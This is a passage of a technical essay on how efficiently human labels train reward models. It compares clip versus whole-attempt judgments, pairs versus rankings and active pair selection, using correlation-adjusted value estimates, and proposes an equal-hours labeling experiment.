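Before 2017, people had judged robots by watching entire attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues compare their 2017 experiments with two such projects by Riad Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014. The 2017 experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison of clips must have taken less than a tenth as long as a comparison of whole attempts. If comparing clips took four seconds, comparing whole attempts took more than 40.

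The 2017 experiments used more human time in total and studied different problems, so they don't establish that clips are more efficient. Akrour and colleagues worked with small discrete tasks and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom (the independent ways in which a system can move). They could assume that the reward was a weighted sum of features chosen by a programmer, which left only a few weights to learn. The 2017 robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and a neural network had to learn the reward without hand-made features. These differences alone could explain why the 2017 experiments needed many more comparisons.

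The two sets of experiments also used different learning algorithms and different people to give the answers. They share no measure of success, so they don't show how much an hour of judging improved performance in each. Both ratios are rough, since Christiano and colleagues give them only as orders of magnitude. A fair comparison would use clips and whole attempts on the same task, but the 2017 test of clip length compared clips only with single frames.

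### What 36 pairs from one list are worth

The 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine are not independent, since one misreading can spoil many of them together. Survey statisticians have the same difficulty when they interview several members of one household, whose answers tend to be alike. They correct for it with the design effect, which reduces $m$ related observations to an equivalent number of independent ones:

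$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between any two observations in the group. With $m = 36$ and an illustrative $\rho = 0.3$, the denominator is 11.5 and the 36 pairs are worth about 3.1 independent ones. The six pairs from a ranking of four are worth 2.4. Longer lists add little more, because the value cannot exceed $1/\rho$, or 3.3.

Whether a ranking is worth collecting depends on how long it takes. If that time is proportional to the number of completions read, ranking four completions takes as long as comparing two pairs, and ranking nine takes as long as comparing four and a half pairs.

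| Correlation | Ranking of four, at the cost of 2 pairs | Ranking of nine, at the cost of 4.5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | worth 4.0 pairs | worth 8.0 pairs |
| 0.2 | worth 3.0 pairs | worth 4.5 pairs |
| 0.3 | worth 2.4 pairs | worth 3.1 pairs |
| 0.4 | worth 2.0 pairs | worth 2.4 pairs |

At a correlation of 0.3, ranking four completions is a more efficient use of time than comparing separate pairs, but ranking nine is less efficient. At 0.1, both rankings are much more efficient than pairs, and ranking nine is nearly as efficient as ranking four.

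The formula is crude because it treats every two comparisons in a list as equally related. In a real ranking, "$A$ over $B$" and "$A$ over $C$" have a completion in common, while "$A$ over $B$" and "$C$ over $D$" do not. The value can be worked out exactly for a simple case, in which the $K$ completions are equally good and every order is equally likely. The number of comparisons that one completion wins is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to $K-1$, which has a variance of $(K^2-1)/12$. If people had judged the same pairs separately, the number of wins would be like the number of heads in $K-1$ coin tosses, with a variance of $(K-1)/4$. The ratio of the two variances is $(K+1)/3$, so the pairs from a ranking are worth

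$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{3}{K+1}$$

separate pairs. This gives 3.6 for a ranking of four and 10.8 for a ranking of nine, both well above their cost in reading time. But the calculation includes no mistakes that run through a whole list, such as a misread request or a tired labeler, and those would lower the value. To choose between 3 and 11, researchers would have to measure how errors cluster, for example by having two people rank the same lists.

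Pairwise judgments about the same items can give overlapping information even when the judge makes each choice separately. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of how experts judge paintings, used a trial to decide how many of the 1,225 possible pairs among 50 paintings to show the experts. In the trial, a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judged all 1,225 pairs. A random 612 of those judgments gave almost the same ranking as the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.986. The correlation is somewhat inflated because the full set includes those 612 judgments, but adding the other 613 changed the ranking little.

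### Choosing more useful pairs

Software can try to skip pairs that add little. The 2017 system built by Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models at once, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks the policies did better when the software picked pairs at random.

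*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) compared more elaborate schemes in a simulation. It gave 100 items hidden values and generated noisy answers from them, with ties most likely between similar items. The baseline used random pairs with the Bradley–Terry model. The alternatives included a Swiss tournament, which matches items with similar running scores in each round. The paper's own variant, Swiss InfoGain, picks the pairs with the largest $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated chance that the first item wins. This product is highest when $p$ is one half, so the method favours pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict.

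Swiss InfoGain recovered the hidden values best at most budgets. It stopped after fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, about 86% fewer than the more than 17,500 that random pairs needed to overtake it. The size of its advantage at small budgets is less clear. According to one passage, the method beat a complete set of 4,950 pairs with a ninth of the data, or about 550 comparisons, which is inconsistent with the later figure of up to 2,500.

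The simulation counts comparisons, not time. People may take longer to compare two similar items than an obvious pair, and Swiss InfoGain picks uncertain pairs. It also needs the results of one round before it can choose the next, so labelers may have to wait, whereas random pairs can all be sent out at the start. The simulated task is also easier than training a reward model, which is trained on only a few completions per prompt and must then score completions for prompts that no one has judged.

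### Lists against pairs at a fixed cost

The saving from lists depends heavily on the assumed cost of a list. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (Haak and Schaer, 2025) simulated ordering 1,000 texts by how biased their wording is. Two texts with hidden scores 90 points apart, on a scale from 1 to 1,000, came out in the right order 80% of the time. Some simulations also gave up to 200 texts a fixed error to imitate an annotator with a consistent prejudice. Lists produced worse rankings than separate pairs for the same number of comparisons, but much better rankings for the same cost.

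| | Lists of ten, three rounds | Pairs, 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 300 | 12,000 |
| Texts shown | 3,000 | 24,000 |
| Comparisons | 13,500 | 12,000 |
| Assumed cost | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| Rank correlation with the true order | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Haak and Schaer set the cost of a list at half the number of texts in it, so a list of ten costs as much as five pairs. They designed this measure for language models, where cost depends on the amount of text. They suggest that it is also a reasonable estimate of human effort, but they did not test it on people. The eightfold saving would disappear only if a person took as long to order a list of ten as to judge 40 pairs. That leaves a wide margin, provided that people order ten texts as accurately as the simulated annotator does. The simulated noise depends on the texts and not on the length of the list, so it does not account for people tiring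 or skimming when lists are long.

The baseline also makes the saving look larger. Pairs reached a correlation of 0.89 at a cost of 4,759 when the software stopped showing texts once they were clearly near the top or bottom. Much of the 12,000 therefore went on comparisons that improved the order only slightly.

A test with an actual language model as the judge gave a similar result. *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) had a model order 15 test cases in a single request and also judge all 105 pairs of them. The list took 98 seconds and cost $0.02, while the pairs took 2,545 seconds and cost $0.47. The list's correlation with the reference order was slightly higher, at 0.864 against 0.854, but that difference means little with 15 cases. Sorting them doesn't require judging every pair, since a standard method that inserts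 items one at a time needs at most 45 comparisons. Even against 45 comparisons, the list would have been about eleven times faster.

One list of 15 took this model about four times as long as one pair. The ratio is unlikely to be the same for people, who have to look back at texts they have half forgotten. In August 2026, Katkuri and colleagues also kept the number of machine requests equal, but they compared two ways of training on the same kind of list.

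### Timings with people

Reducing the number of comparisons may save proportionally less time. In *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022), raters ordered 50 medical images by the severity of their visual defects. Comparing every pair would have required 1,225 comparisons, but a sorting algorithm that chose each pair from the earlier answers needed only 209 on average. The raters spent longer on each comparison, possibly because they had fewer to do, so the time saved was less than the 83% reduction in comparisons. The extra care may have improved their answers.

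*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) timed people who judged paintings. A rating took 27.3 seconds on average, and a choice between two paintings took 10.7. For 1,000 paintings with five judgments each, ratings would take about 38 hours and choices about 15, or 61% less time. But the model trained on choices needed ten per painting for comparable performance, which would take about 30 hours, only 21% less than ratings. The sample was small, and the researchers excluded one of seven participants from the choices and two of seven from the ratings because they seemed disengaged.

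*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) used a better design, in which the same eight people did every task. They rated captions, chose between captions of one image, and chose between captions of different images, while software timed each question. Neither study included a ranking task, so their timings can't show whether labelers should see two texts or nine at a time.

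None of these studies had people spend equal time labeling pairs and rankings and then compared the resulting reward models. The simulations held labeling effort equal but used no human labelers, and the studies with people measured ratings, pairs or sorting.

### A test with equal hours

A research group with a few labelers could fill this gap. The design below compares pairs, best-of-four choices and rankings of nine.

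1. Put several thousand prompts in a random order and have one language model write nine completions of each. Every format draws from this pool in the same order.
2. Train all the labelers in all three formats, then have each of them spend equal time on each, in an order that varies from person to person. This prevents a fast or careful labeler from giving one format an advantage.
3. Record the time for every query, including reading and corrections, and stop each format at the same number of hours.
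4. Train the same reward model on each set of answers, several times with different random starts. Keep all the comparisons from one ranking in the same batch.
5. Test every reward model on one set of pairs, with new prompts, that other people have labeled separately.

Labelers comparing pairs will cover more prompts in the same time, and the main result should include this advantage. A second analysis could use only the prompts labeled in all three formats, which would show how much of any difference comes from wider coverage.

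The trend that Stiennon and colleagues measured determines how large the test set must be. If an hour of labeling in one format is worth twice as many labels as an hour in another, the accuracies should differ by about 1.1 points. If exactly one of the two reward models is right on 15% of the test pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is $\sqrt{0.15/n}$ for $n$ test pairs. With 5,000 pairs, it is about 0.55 points, half the expected difference. Detecting a 50% advantage would take about 15,000 pairs. At two minutes per pair, labeling 5,000 test pairs takes 167 hours. Collecting the 8,000 comparisons at which the trend begins takes 267 hours in the pair format, and the other two formats get the same time. The total is about 970 hours, or four weeks of full-time work for six people.

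The results should include accuracy after a quarter, half and all of the labeling hours. Researchers can then compare how long labelers needed with each format to reach the same accuracy, which is easier to interpret than a one-point difference in accuracy.

A reward model trained on pairs might score better on a test set of pairs, since Bansal and colleagues found signs that models do better when the evaluation uses the same kind of label as their training. To check for this, researchers could have a few experts discuss several hundred of the test pairs until they agree, then see whether the formats still rank in the same order under the experts' labels.

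Accuracy on pairs also predicts the quality of the trained policy only imperfectly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) simulated test sets with the same total number of comparisons but different numbers of responses per prompt. With more responses per prompt, accuracy better predicted how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, though the benefit faded quickly when the total number of comparisons was small. For policies trained with PPO, more responses brought no clear benefit. Researchers comparing formats should therefore also train a policy with each reward model and have people compare the policies' answers without knowing which format produced which policy.
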